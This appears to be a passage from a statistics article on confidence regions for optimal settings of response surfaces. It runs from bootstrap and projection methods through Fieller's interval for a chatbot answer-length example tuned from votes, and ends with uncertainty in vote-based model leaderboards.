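2. Divide each residual by √(1 − h), where h measures how strongly that run pulls the fitted surface towards itself. Without this correction the residuals would be too small, because a fitted surface passes closer to its own data than the true surface does.
3. Draw a new set of residuals with replacement, add them to the fitted values, refit the surface and find its highest point within the range.
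4. Repeat the third step 2,000 times and smooth the resulting optima into a density, which is high where they are crowded.
5. Find the contour of that density that encloses the required share of the optima, such as 1,800 of the 2,000 for a 90% region.

A density contour can follow a bent or lopsided cloud of points and can split into separate regions, which neither of Park's shapes can do. Pooling the residuals is safe here because Gibb and colleagues simulated noise with the same standard deviation everywhere.

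Both test surfaces cover a square from −1.4 to 1.4 in each setting. The simulated experiment has 13 runs, five of them at the centre, with a noise standard deviation of 3. The concave surface has its peak at (0.83, 0.82), which is hard to locate because it is only 4.1 units higher than the centre of the square and 2.0 higher than the nearest corner. The saddle surface reaches its highest value at (−1.4, 0.46), on the left edge.

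Coverage was too low on both surfaces. On the concave one, the region had to extend to the 99.5% contour to contain the true peak in 90% of experiments, and that contour leaves out only ten of the 2,000 optima. No contour did better than about 91%, so in roughly one experiment in eleven the true peak was outside the entire cloud of optima. On the saddle, the 95% contour was enough for 90% coverage. Gibb and colleagues suggest that the saddle was easier because nearly all its optima were on one edge, so the region had to cover only one dimension.

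Raising the number of resamples to 4,000 or 6,000 made no significant difference, since extra resamples can't correct the error in a peak fitted to 13 noisy runs. Coverage did approach the nominal level on both surfaces when the number of runs increased to 26 and then 208.

The standard formulas for this design show why 13 runs are too few. Each curvature coefficient has a standard error of about 1.1, while the true values are −2.8 and −2.5. The estimated best value of each setting has a standard error of about 0.44, and the true peak is only 0.57 to 0.58 from the edges. With 208 runs, that standard error drops to 0.11, so the edges are about five standard errors away and rarely affect the estimate.

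Using a 99.5% contour to get 90% coverage is an example of calibration, a technique that Loh proposed in 1987. Gibb and colleagues could read the right contour off their simulations because they knew the true peak. In a real experiment, one would have to treat the fitted surface as the truth, simulate new experiments from it, run the whole procedure on each, and find the contour that contains the fitted peak 90% of the time. With 500 simulated experiments and 2,000 resamples each, that takes a million refits. The right contour also depends on the surface, as the difference between 99.5% and 95% shows, so a badly fitted surface can give a bad correction. For the concave surface, no calibration could have produced a 95% region from 13 runs.

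### Staying inside the range

Gibb and colleagues considered three ways of turning resampled optima into a region and kept only the percentile method, which uses the optima without shifting them. Every resampled optimum is within the experimental range, so the region can be too. They used a smoothing formula designed for bounded ranges because ordinary smoothing distorts the density near an edge.

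The other two methods correspond to Park's rectangle and ellipse. Park's rectangle reflects the resampled optima around the estimate. If the estimate is 1.3 and a resampled optimum is 0.8, the reflection is at 1.8, beyond the limit of 1.4. If the estimate is exactly 1.4, no resampled optimum can be higher, so all the reflections are at 1.4 or above and only the edge is inside the range. Park's ellipse is symmetric around the estimate, so it also extends outside the range when the estimate is near an edge. It also requires a good estimate of the covariance matrix, which Gibb and colleagues doubt that resampling can provide in such small experiments.

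### Trimming the optima or trimming the models

Gibb and colleagues discard the outermost resampled optima. Del Castillo and his co-authors call this the direct approach and advise against it. Their R package, OptimaRegion, uses the projection method, which Rao described in 1973:

1. Resample the residuals and refit the surface many times, keeping each set of coefficients.
2. Rank the sets by Tukey depth, which is low for a set on the outside of the cloud of coefficients and high for one in the middle. For a 90% region, discard the shallowest 10%.
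3. Find the optimum of every remaining surface and draw the convex hull around all of them.

Trotta and colleagues built their region for the moulded plastic parts in much the same way. Projection is appealing because it guarantees that the coverage of the optimum is at least as high as that of the coefficients. The region includes the optimum of every retained surface, so it must include the true optimum whenever the set of retained coefficients includes the true ones. This guarantee is exact for a complete region of coefficients and approximate for a finite sample of them.

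Del Castillo and colleagues compared the two approaches on a surface with the same curvatures and interaction as Gibb's concave surface. They moved the peak close to the centre, at (−0.17, −0.18), and lowered the noise standard deviation to 2. Each row of the table comes from 1,000 simulated experiments, with 1,000 resamples per experiment.

| Method | Observations | Nominal level | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
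| Direct | 55 | 90% | 84.3% |
| Direct | 1,100 | 90% | 86.8% |
| Projection | 1,100 | 80% | 93.0% |
| Projection | 1,100 | 90% | 97.9% |
| Projection | 1,100 | 95% | 98.1% |

The explanation comes from Woutersen and Ham (2013), in *Calculating Confidence Intervals for Continuous and Discontinuous Functions of Parameters*. An extreme optimum can come from extreme coefficients, which the data make implausible, or from ordinary coefficients to which the optimum is very sensitive. Direct trimming removes both, although the data give no reason to exclude the ordinary coefficients.

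Woutersen and Ham give an example in which the trimmed bootstrap interval misses the truth every time, at any sample size. The data are normal with a true mean of 0, and the interval is for the square root of the mean's absolute value, which is also 0. Practically every resample gives a positive number, so after the lowest 2.5% are trimmed, the interval begins above 0. In a model of online dating with over a hundred parameters, they found that trimmed intervals were about half as long as projected ones.

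This probably doesn't explain the 86.8%, though. With 1,100 observations, even the package's 95% region has an average area of only 0.007, about that of a circle with a radius of 0.05. Over such short distances, the peak of this surface moves almost in proportion to the coefficients, so the resampled peaks should be close to normally distributed. Direct trimming works in that situation because the middle 90% of normally distributed peaks gives 90% coverage, even though some of the discarded peaks come from ordinary coefficients. Gibb and colleagues also trimmed optima directly, and their coverage approached the nominal level.

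Gibb and colleagues use a smoothed contour for the boundary, while OptimaRegion uses a convex hull, which joins the outermost points with straight lines and leaves out the area just beyond them. If the direct regions in the table were also hulls, each would surround 900 optima with about 20 corners, and a standard result on convex hulls implies that coverage would fall by about two percentage points, to 88%. The simulated coverage of 86.8% has a standard error of 1.1 points, so it is compatible with 88%.

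OptimaRegion resamples ordinary residuals, without the correction in Gibb's second step. With 55 observations and six coefficients, these residuals are about 6% too small, which by itself would reduce 90% coverage to about 87%. The effect of the hull lowers it further to about 85%, close to the 84.3% in the table. By 1,100 observations the residuals are almost the right size. The comparison with Gibb's results is also less conclusive than it looks, because their largest experiment had only 208 runs and a shortfall of two points could easily go undetected in their 500 repetitions. The evidence against direct trimming is therefore strongest for small samples, where both groups found low coverage.

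Projection has the opposite problem, as its 90% region contains the peak about 98% of the time. The trimming step is a more likely cause than the convex hull, which del Castillo and colleagues blame, because a hull around a roughly elliptical cloud makes a region slightly too small. Trimming discards a surface when its six coefficients are unusual as a set, which often has little to do with the location of its peak. Many surfaces with extreme peaks therefore survive, and the hull around the remaining peaks covers nearly the whole cloud. The excess coverage would be worse in a model with more coefficients.

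In *Confidence Sets for Optimal Factor Levels of a Response Surface*, Wan, Liu and colleagues agree that Rao's method is often too conservative and offer an exact alternative for normally distributed coefficients. Their region excludes a setting if another setting's fitted response is higher by more than c standard errors of the difference. They find c by simulation, separately for each setting. In an experiment that gave two cancer drugs to 127 mice with leukaemia, their 95% region contained 451 points of a fine grid of doses. A simpler version, with one conservative c for all settings, contained 840. An earlier method by Peterson, Cahya and del Castillo contained only 381, but its c was too small, which gave it a 6.6% chance, instead of 5%, of wrongly excluding a true optimum at one dose combination.

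Wan and colleagues object to bootstrap regions because their true confidence level is hard to establish in a finite sample. A simulation measures coverage for one surface with one amount of noise, and coverage may differ on another surface. For example, Gibb's concave surface is del Castillo's shifted by one unit in each setting, which brings the peak much closer to the edges of the range.

### The price of a flexible surface

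The quadratic simulations fit a quadratic to data generated from a quadratic surface. Real surfaces may have several bumps, and if a quadratic fits them badly, its confidence region can shrink around the wrong place as data are added. OptimaRegion therefore also fits thin plate splines, which are smooth surfaces with no fixed formula, fitted to follow the data with a penalty for bending.

Del Castillo and colleagues tested the splines on a five-by-five square. The true surface had several bumps, the highest reaching about 1.03, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.5. With 100 observations, the nominal 95% region contained the true peak 98.8% of the time, but it filled 52% of the square on average. With 500 observations, it still filled 16%. With 300 observations, 95% of the regions included one point where the true response was only about a quarter of its maximum. Part of the area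 may come from the convex hull, which includes everything between separate clusters of optima, even if no resampled surface has its peak there.

The choice of model can also move the region. When fitted to 360 measurements of how many cells a two-component drug killed, the quadratic model gave a 95% region that was a thin line along the limit of the tested doses. The spline model gave a region that extended into the interior. Del Castillo and colleagues prefer the spline for these data, although it leaves more uncertainty about the best dose.

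For the polymer experiment, the package gives a single 90% region around the fitted peak. The region is a convex hull, which is always in one piece, so this is little evidence that the resampled optima cluster together. However, the average of the retained optima is (0.50, −0.50, 0.15), very close to the fitted peak, which suggests that few resampled surfaces had their maximum far away.

OptimaRegion handles polynomials up to the third degree in at most five settings and splines in at most two. The main obstacle is finding the highest point of every resampled surface. A search from many starting points is practical with two settings but not with five, so for larger polynomials the package uses an algorithm guaranteed to find the global maximum. More settings also require more data. A full cubic in five settings has 56 coefficients, and in the five-setting simulations, which used 4,500 to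 7,500 measurements, the regions contained the true peak 95% to 97% of the time. According to the package manual, *Confidence Regions for Optima of Response Surfaces* (del Castillo, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the functions for two settings average repeated measurements at the same combination of settings before fitting, so a combination measured ten times counts no more than one measured once.

### When the best setting is at the limit

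The bootstrap performed fairly well on Gibb's saddle, even though the best setting is on an edge. The surface rises steeply towards that edge, at about 14.6 units per unit of the setting, so noise rarely moves the fitted optimum away. Problems arise when the surface levels off just as it reaches the edge, so that the peak would be there even without the restriction. For example, a sampling temperature can't go below zero, and the true peak might be at zero or just above it.

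Andrews (2000), in *Inconsistency of the Bootstrap when a Parameter is on the Boundary*, showed that the standard bootstrap can fail when the true parameter is at the edge of its allowed range, however large the sample is. Woutersen and Ham restate his example. The data are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean that cannot be negative, so the estimate is the sample mean or zero, whichever is larger. If the true mean is zero, half of all experiments give an estimate of exactly zero, so half of the resampled estimates should be zero too. But the share is only 16% when the sample mean is one standard error above zero, and 84% when it is one standard error below. A larger sample shrinks the standard error, but the sample mean is still a random number of standard errors from zero. Cavaliere, Georgiev and Zanelli (2024), in *Parameters on the Boundary in Predictive Regression*, describe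 the result as a bootstrap distribution that stays random in the limit.

Even so, some bootstrap intervals are valid. Woutersen and Ham obtain a valid 95% interval by computing the usual interval for an unrestricted mean and cutting it off at zero. In this example, the percentile interval is equivalent. Park's reflected interval does much worse. Suppose the true mean is half a standard error above zero. In 31% of experiments, the sample mean is negative, so the estimate is zero and no resampled estimate is lower. The reflection then puts the whole interval at or below zero, where it can't contain the true mean. Including other misses, its coverage is 57%, compared with 95% for the percentile interval. Coverage is therefore a better reason to prefer the percentile method near a limit than keeping the region within the allowed range.

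A limit on one setting also affects the estimates of the others. Lee, Bhattacharya and Subba Rao (2026), in *Statistical inference for boundary constrained parameters*, derive the large-sample distribution of an estimate that minimises a loss under such limits. With two settings, let the loss near its minimum be ½w₁₁x₁² + w₁₂x₁x₂ + ½w₂₂x₂², with x₁ and x₂ measured from the minimum. If the limit stops x₁ at a distance d above its unrestricted best value, the best x₂ falls by d · w₁₂/w₂₂. For example, if w₁₂ is half of w₂₂ and d is 0.2, the best x₂ falls by 0.1. This shift occurs only in experiments where the first setting hits its limit, so the estimate of the second no longer follows a normal distribution, even if its own limits are far away. An interval for the second setting that ignores the limit on the first can therefore have the wrong coverage.

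Experimenters usually can't tell whether the true optimum is exactly at a limit or only near it, and some popular repairs depend on the difference. Drawing resamples smaller than the original data set can restore the right distribution when the optimum is exactly at the limit. But according to *Uniformly Valid Inference Under Interactive and High-Dimensional Constraints* (2026), Andrews and Guggenberger showed in 2010 that such methods don't control the error rate uniformly when the true value may be close to the limit. Cavaliere and colleagues instead move the limit in the resampled problem by an amount calculated from the data, so that the resampled estimates have about the same position relative to their limit as the original estimate has relative to the real one.

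## One setting tuned from votes: how far the best value moves when new votes arrive

Votes carry less information than measurements, but with a single setting, a few lines of algebra still give the uncertainty in the best value. In this invented example, a company can adjust the length of its chatbot's answers on a scale from −1 (shortest) to 1 (longest), with the current length at 0. It shows people two answers to the same prompt and asks which they prefer. In 400 votes, the longest answers beat the current length 45% of the time. In another 400, the shortest answers beat the current length 30% of the time. The company wants to know the best value of the setting, x.

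### From 800 votes to a best value

Suppose the votes follow the Bradley–Terry model and the reward is a quadratic, r(x) = bx − cx². It needs no constant term, because votes determine only differences between scores. The reward at the current length is then zero, and the two vote shares give two equations:

b − c = ln(0.45/0.55) = −0.201

−b − c = ln(0.30/0.70) = −0.847.

Solving them gives b = 0.323 and c = 0.524. The slope of the reward, b − 2cx, is zero at x = b/(2c) = 0.31, so the fitted optimum is an answer somewhat longer than the current ones.

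The standard error comes from the two log-odds, u = −0.201 and v = −0.847. A log-odds estimated from n votes with a share p has a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)), which is 1/99 for u and 1/84 for v. In terms of u and v, the best value is (v − u)/(2(u + v)). A small change in u moves it by 0.77 times as much, and a small change in v by 0.18 times as much in the other direction. If the votes are independent,

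variance of the best value ≈ 0.77²/99 + 0.18²/84 ≈ 0.0064.

The standard error is the square root, 0.080, and the 95% interval is 0.31 ± 1.96 × 0.080, or 0.15 to 0.47. This calculation, called the delta method, treats the best value as a linear function of the vote shares, which is reasonable as long as the shares can't move far.

About 94% of the variance comes from the votes on long answers. The company already knows that short answers are unpopular, and exactly how unpopular they are hardly affects the peak. If roughly 640 of the 800 votes had been on long answers and 160 on short ones, the standard error would have been 0.069.

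### Fresh votes and added votes

If the company collects another 800 votes of the same kind, how far the best value moves depends on how the company uses them.

Fitting the new votes alone could serve as a check on the first result. The difference between the two optima has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.080 = 0.113, so they are within 0.22 of each other in 95% of repetitions.

More likely, it would add the new votes to the old ones and refit. The combined optimum is approximately a weighted average of the old optimum and the one from the new votes alone. With 800 of each, it lies about halfway between them, so the standard deviation of the movement is half of 0.113, or 0.057. In general, if m new votes join n old ones, the combined optimum moves m/(n + m) of the way towards the new one, and the standard deviation of the movement is

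SE × √(m/(n + m)),

where SE is the standard error of the old optimum.

| New votes | Use | Standard deviation of the movement |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Added to the first 800 | 0.036 |
| 800 | Added to the first 800 | 0.057 |
| 8,000 | Added to the first 800 | 0.076 |
| Unlimited | Added to the first 800 | 0.080 |
| 800 | Fitted alone | 0.113 |

The confidence interval corresponds to the fourth row, which gives the distance between the present optimum and the one that unlimited votes would give. Adding a finite number of votes moves the optimum less than this, because the old votes stay in the fit and keep their errors. Fitting only a fresh batch of the same size moves it more, because the new votes have their own errors. A 95% confidence interval contains the optimum from such a batch only about 83% of the time, so a second optimum outside the first interval doesn't by itself show that people's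 tastes have changed.

A small movement after a refit is also weak evidence of accuracy. If 200 extra votes shift the best value by only 0.02, that is well within the expected 0.036, but the best value could still be 0.15 away from where unlimited votes would put it.

If the first 800 votes came from paid annotators and the next 800 from customers, the best value could move by much more than any of these figures.

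### What the wrong length costs

The reward changes little across the interval from 0.15 to 0.47, even though the interval covers about a sixth of the available range, because a quadratic is flat at its peak. At a distance d from the best value, the reward is lower by cd². At either end of the interval, d is 0.157, so the loss is 0.524 × 0.157² = 0.013 in log-odds. Answers of the best length would beat answers at either end in 50.3% of direct comparisons. The company would need about 190,000 votes to detect that difference reliably in a head-to-head test.

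So the company can be unsure of the best setting and still be nearly certain that it is losing very little. Averaged over repetitions, the loss from using the fitted optimum is c times the squared standard error, or 0.0034 in log-odds. This average loss is inversely proportional to the number of votes, while the width of the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of that number, so four times as many votes would cut the average loss to a quarter and halve the interval.

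The benefit of tuning is small as well. The fitted optimum is only 0.050 better than the current length (standard error 0.023), which corresponds to a win rate of 51.2%. The votes are fairly clear evidence that slightly longer answers are better, but many users may not notice the difference.

For some decisions, the range of acceptable settings is more useful than a confidence interval. If the company is indifferent to losses below 0.02 in log-odds (a win rate of 50.5%), the fitted curve puts that range at 0.11 to 0.50, which happens to be close to the confidence interval here. With ten times as many votes, though, the confidence interval would shrink to about a third of its width, while the range of acceptable settings would stay about as wide because its width depends on the curvature of the reward.

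### Forty votes per pair

With only 40 votes per pair and the same percentages, the long answers win 18 votes and the short ones 12. The fitted optimum is still 0.31, but its standard error grows to 0.25, and the delta method gives an interval of −0.19 to 0.80.

Resampling shows why that interval is doubtful. Each resample draws 40 votes from each pair, so the win counts are binomial and we can calculate the probabilities exactly instead of simulating them. In about 7% of resamples, the best value is at the upper limit of 1, which the delta-method interval excludes. In about 1.4%, the curvature is zero or has the wrong sign, so the fitted curve has no interior peak. For example, if the long answers win 25 votes and the short ones 16, the curve is a valley with its highest point at the upper limit. With 400 votes per pair, both outcomes are rare enough to ignore.

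The resampled optima therefore have a long upper tail, and more than 2.5% of them are exactly at the limit of 1, so the 95% percentile interval extends to 1. At such a limit, ordinary bootstrap intervals can contain the true optimum less often than their stated level.

*With or Without U* (Lind and Mehlum, 2007) argues that the usual test for a hump-shaped relationship is flawed and derives a replacement, which requires the slope to be reliably positive at the lower limit of the range and reliably negative at the upper limit. With 400 votes per pair, the fitted slope at the upper limit, x = 1, is −0.72 with a standard error of 0.16, so it is reliably negative. With 40 votes per pair, the standard error is 0.51, which puts the slope 1.4 standard errors below zero. The company then couldn't rule out, at the usual 5% level, that people's preference for longer answers continues up to the longest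 ones it offers.

At this sample size, choosing the wrong length also starts to make a noticeable difference. The longest answers are still among the plausible optima, but if the fitted curve is right, they would lose to answers of the best length 56% to 44%.

### Fieller's interval for a ratio

With 40 votes, the estimate of the best value, b/(2c), is unreliable because it divides by the curvature c, which is uncertain. A small error in c can produce a large error in the ratio. The delta method can't reflect this because it approximates the ratio with a straight line.

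The statistician Fieller found a way around the division in papers published between 1932 and 1954. For the peak of a quadratic in one setting, it amounts to Box and Hunter's test for a level point. The fitted slope b − 2cx is a simple sum of b and c, so its standard error is easy to calculate and involves no division. The 95% region contains every x for which

(b − 2cx)² ≤ 1.96² × variance of (b − 2cx).

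This is a quadratic inequality in x, and the roots of the quadratic are normally the ends of the interval. The region is exact when the estimates of b and c are normally distributed with a known variance, a condition that log-odds based on a few hundred votes nearly meet.

For the company, the results are:

| Votes per pair | Delta method | Fieller |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.15 to 0.47 | 0.17 to 0.50 |
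| 40 | −0.19 to 0.80 | −0.16 to 2.57 |

With 400 votes, the two methods nearly agree, although Fieller's interval extends further above the estimate than below it. With 40 votes, its upper end is far outside the permitted range, and cutting it off at the limit leaves −0.16 to 1. The company can conclude from these votes that the best answers aren't much shorter than the current ones, but it can't put an upper limit on their length.

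von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, give a picture of the method. Plot the estimate as a point, with 2c on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical one. The ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. Draw an ellipse around the point to represent the errors in both coordinates, then draw the two lines from the origin that just touch it. Their slopes are the ends of Fieller's interval. If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, the curvature could be zero, and the region splits into two unbounded parts, as in Sambucini's chemical example. If the ellipse contains the origin, every line through the origin crosses it, and the region is the whole line.

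In the chatbot example, if the percentages stay the same, the 95% region is unbounded with fewer than about 31 votes per pair. With fewer than about 24, it contains every possible value. This happens, for example, with 20 votes per pair, of which the long answers win nine and the short ones six.

*Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors* (2026) describes a published 95% interval that covers every possible value of the relative weight of an interest rate in an economic model. The paper presents this as embarrassing, because such an interval should have 100% confidence. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to confidence limits for ratios, explains that these regions count as successes in the coverage of the whole procedure. Suppose 10% of experiments produce a region without limits. These regions always contain the true ratio, so the other 90% need to contain it only 94.4% of the time for overall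 coverage to be 95%. The 95% is an average over informative and uninformative experiments, and anyone who gets an uninformative region can recognize it.

Von Luxburg and Franz cite proofs that a method that always gives a bounded interval can have coverage arbitrarily far below the stated level, and they therefore reject bootstrapping a ratio directly. That seems too strict for the chatbot. If a resampled curve is a hump, its peak is below some value x whenever its slope at x is negative. The 2.5% and 97.5% points of the resampled peaks are therefore almost exactly Fieller's limits if the resampled slopes are roughly normal. Taking percentiles of the resampled peaks is fine when nearly every resample gives a hump, as happens with 400 votes. Using their standard deviation is riskier, because a few resamples with almost no curvature can dominate it if the setting has no limits.

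When the sign of the curvature is in doubt, one can still bootstrap the slope instead of the peak. Hwang's 1995 method divides the slope by its standard error, replaces the cut-off of 1.96 with one taken from resamples, and then solves Fieller's inequality as before. Von Luxburg and Franz simulated both methods at a nominal level of 90%, with normally distributed data and with strongly skewed data. In both cases, Fieller's regions covered the true ratio slightly too often and Hwang's slightly too rarely, so the bootstrap version had no clear advantage.

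Economists have compared Fieller's interval with the delta method for this problem, estimating the peak of a fitted quadratic. In simulations, Lye and Hirschberg (2004), in *Confidence bounds for the extremum determined by a quadratic regression*, found that Fieller's interval can have better coverage unless the data determine the curvature very precisely. For the chatbot, the curvature is 7.1 standard errors from zero with 400 votes per pair and 2.2 with 40, which matches where the two intervals start to differ.

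### Several settings at once

With several settings, the single curvature becomes a matrix and the same reasoning applies. Let g be the fitted slope at the true optimum, with one entry per setting. The true slope there is zero, so g consists entirely of estimation error. Near the peak, the slope changes by H times the distance moved, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The fitted optimum is the point where the fitted slope returns to zero, so

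fitted optimum − true optimum ≈ −H⁻¹g.

If C is the covariance matrix of g, the covariance of the fitted optimum is approximately

H⁻¹ C H⁻¹.

For the chatbot, H is −2c = −1.048 and the variance of the fitted slope at the optimum is 0.0070. The formula gives 0.0070/1.048² = 0.0064, the same variance as before. In practice, we evaluate H and C at the fitted optimum because the true optimum is unknown. This formula also uses the delta method, and it fails in the same way when a curvature could be zero.

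The inverse of H appears twice, so most of the uncertainty is in the flat directions. Suppose two settings have effects on the reward that don't interact, with curvatures of 1 and 0.1, and the fitted slope has a standard error of 0.07 in both directions. The standard error of the best value is then 0.07 for the first setting and 0.7 for the second.

Errors in the second setting can lose more reward, even though the reward is flatter in that direction. The loss at a distance d from the optimum is half the curvature times d². At 1.96 standard errors, the loss is 0.009 in log-odds for the first setting and 0.094 for the second. The second loss is about ten times as large because the optimum can be ten times as far away. A narrow permitted range limits the loss if it contains the true peak. If that range is 0.3 wide, choosing the wrong value of the second setting loses at most 0.0045.

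Ignoring the minus sign of H, the average loss over all directions is half the trace of H⁻¹C (the sum of its diagonal entries). Developers who care mainly about performance could report this number instead of or alongside a region for the settings.

### Whether the reward is a quadratic

Two vote shares determine two coefficients exactly, so the company's quadratic would have fitted any votes. The 800 votes at three lengths therefore can't test whether the reward is quadratic. For example, x³ − x is zero at −1, 0 and 1, so adding any multiple of it to the reward changes none of the predicted vote shares in the data. If the true reward were the quadratic plus 0.2 times this term, the two would differ by at most 0.08 in log-odds anywhere in the range, but the true peak would be at 0.13, outside the 95% interval. Resampling would not reveal this error, because every resample uses the same three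 lengths.

A fitted quadratic can have a peak that the scores don't show. If the scores at −1, 0 and 1 were −0.9, 0 and 0.2, the reward would rise at every step, but the fitted curve would peak at 0.79 and then fall.

The company could compare lengths of 0.5 and −0.5 as a check. The quadratic predicts that 0.5 wins 58% of the time, and the cubic version predicts 54%. But the quadratic's prediction has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, which comes from the original votes, so the two predictions would be only about two standard errors apart even with unlimited votes on the new pair.

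Some outside evidence comes from *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025), which studies the settings that govern how neural networks train, such as the learning rate. For each of three tasks (pretraining a small language model, fine-tuning a language model and classifying images), Lourie, He and Cho trained 1,024 networks with randomly chosen settings. They then checked whether the scores were distributed as they would be if the loss were quadratic near its best value. In a quadratic bowl with k curved directions, the share of settings within a distance ε of the best loss is proportional to ε^(k/2), so halving ε halves the share if k is 2 and divides it by eight if k is 6. After allowing for random noise between training runs, this pattern fitted the best 44% of the pretraining runs, 57% of the fine-tuning runs and 34% of the image runs. For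 two other image networks, it fitted only the best 18% and 20%.

That is a surprisingly large region for such a simple shape, although the test is indirect because it uses only the scores, not where in the search space they occurred. Lourie, He and Cho point out that several equally good minima would give the same distribution, so a good fit doesn't establish that there is a single optimum, or where it is. The shape also depends on the scale. They recommend searching positive settings such as the learning rate on a logarithmic scale, and a curve that is quadratic on that scale is lopsided on a linear one.

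They also found fewer curved directions than settings in every experiment. The image networks had seven or eight adjustable settings but behaved as if they had about two, and the fine-tuned language models had five but behaved as if they had one. This makes a good score easier to find but a confidence region harder to construct. If H has a direction with no curvature, it has no inverse, so the covariance formula cannot be used. The data may determine one combination of settings well and barely constrain the rest. An interval for that combination is then more informative than a separate interval for each setting.

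Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on language models of different sizes in *Small-Scale Experiments*. The quadratic pattern fitted only the best 7% to 8% of random configurations at 4 million parameters, but up to 50% at 268 million. The number of curved directions fell to one as the models grew. Quadratics seem to describe larger models better, at least up to 268 million parameters, which is far smaller than current commercial models.

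Lourie and colleagues also fitted quadratics to the settings, which is closer to what the chatbot company did. They used models of up to 34 million parameters to predict the losses of a 268-million-parameter model for settings in its quadratic region. The best version, which let the optimal settings change with model size, had a typical error of 0.08 bits per character, compared with 0.14 when the settings were ignored. None of the versions fully captured the loss surface, and their ranking depended on details of the fitting. Extending a quadratic to a larger model is a harder test than fitting one at a single size, so these errors don't show that a quadratic is a poor local description. They do suggest that when a company tunes a setting on a small model and then switches to a larger one, the best value is likely to move by an amount that the company couldn't estimate by resampling the small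 model's data.

All these experiments measured training or test performance directly. It is still unknown whether rewards learned from votes are as close to quadratic, and votes are a much noisier way to find out. If a company has a few hundred votes to spare, spreading them over five or six lengths instead of three would at least reveal a badly wrong shape, though it would locate the peak somewhat less precisely if the quadratic is right.

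## A leaderboard built from votes: when the best option comes from a list

Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) explains how the developers convert these votes into Bradley–Terry scores. The site, now called Arena, had 9.2 million votes on 427 models by 22 November 2026 (Arena, 2026).

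These were the top four that week, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology site:

| Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
| Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 |

The scores use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon corresponds to winning 51% of direct comparisons.

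### Resampling the votes

Bootstrapping a leaderboard means repeatedly resampling the votes, refitting all the scores and noting which model comes first. A model's interval is the middle 95% of its refitted scores, and its winning share is the share of resamples in which it comes first.

*SWE-Duel* (2026) bootstrapped a tournament between 11 coding agents, resampling its matches 1,000 times. Six agents had 95% rank intervals that included first place, and the data didn't distinguish any agent from the one ranked next to it. Arena used to bootstrap its intervals but now calculates them with a formula. *Arena-Rank*, a post by LMArena, the company behind the site, lists this among the changes that made its ranking software over 30 times faster.

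In large samples the resampled scores are roughly normal, so we can estimate a winning share from the published margins. If these are 95% margins, the top two scores have standard errors of 5.1 and 2.6 points. If the errors are also independent, the 7-point gap has a standard error of 5.7, so it is 1.23 standard errors above zero. Carbon would beat Argon in about 89% of resamples.

### What happens at a tie

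It's tempting to read that 89% as the chance that Carbon would win again with new votes. A tie shows why this is wrong. Let d be the estimated gap between models A and B, and s its standard error. In large samples, the resampled gaps are normally distributed around d with standard deviation s, so the share of resamples in which A wins is

S = Φ(d/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the two models are equally good, d/s is itself a standard normal variable, Z. For any u between 0 and 1,

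P(S ≤ u) = P(Φ(Z) ≤ u) = P(Z ≤ Φ⁻¹(u)) = u.

The bootstrap share is therefore spread uniformly between 0 and 1. New votes would favour each model half the time, but a share near 3% or 97% is as likely as one near 50%. In one experiment in ten, one of the two models wins more than 95% of the resamples. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because d and s shrink together. The bootstrap has the same problem when a true value is at the limit of its range, as in Andrews's example.

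In this two-model case, 1 − S is the one-sided p-value for the claim that A is better, so Carbon's 89% is a p-value of 0.11, which is weak evidence.

Even without a tie, the share overstates how repeatable the result is, because new votes have sampling error too. If we knew nothing about the gap between Carbon and Argon before seeing any votes, the probability that a new batch of the same size, fitted alone, would put Carbon ahead is Φ(1.23/√2), or 81%. If Arena added the new batch to the old votes, Carbon would have a 96% chance of staying ahead.

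With two models, one could still use the shares to decide which might be best, by keeping any model that wins more than 5% of resamples. This rule would wrongly drop a tied model only 5% of the time, but it fails for longer lists. With ten equally good models, the average share is 10%, and any given model falls below 5% in roughly half of all experiments.

### Confidence sets for the best item

A better approach tests each item separately and keeps those that the data can't rule out. Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, test whether an item r could be the best as follows:

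1. Split the data into two halves.
2. In one half, find r's strongest rival, which is the item with the best average among all the others.
3. In the other half, test whether this rival is better than r, using an ordinary one-sided test at the 5% level. Keep r unless the test finds that it is worse.

The rival is chosen using separate data, so the last step is a single comparison and needs no correction for the length of the list. If r is one of several tied winners, no rival is truly better, so in large samples the test drops r at most 5% of the time. This guarantee applies to each tied winner individually. Covering all of them at once is harder. Kim and Ramdas report that the model confidence set, an established method for this, is slow and tends to keep too many items.

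Their method assumes that every item is scored on the same test data, but one could follow the same steps with Bradley–Terry scores fitted to each half of the votes. Suppose both halves reproduced the published Arena scores. Standard errors would be √2 times as large as with all the votes, so the test would drop Argon if it trailed Carbon by more than 13 points, Neon by more than 16 and Muse Wonder by more than 14. Argon trails by 7 points, Neon by 14 and Muse Wonder by 16, so the confidence set would contain Carbon, Argon and Neon. Without splitting, the cut-off for Neon would be 11 points and Neon would drop out, but the same lucky votes could then both make Carbon the rival and count against Neon.

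Arena publishes a simpler measure, the rank spread. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Carbon, Argon and Neon could all be first by this rule, and Muse Wonder is borderline because its interval ends at 1517, where Carbon's begins. Two models can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. Carbon's and Argon's intervals would overlap until the gap between their scores reached 15 points, but a direct 95% test would detect a difference at about 11.

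### Two votes out of 57,477

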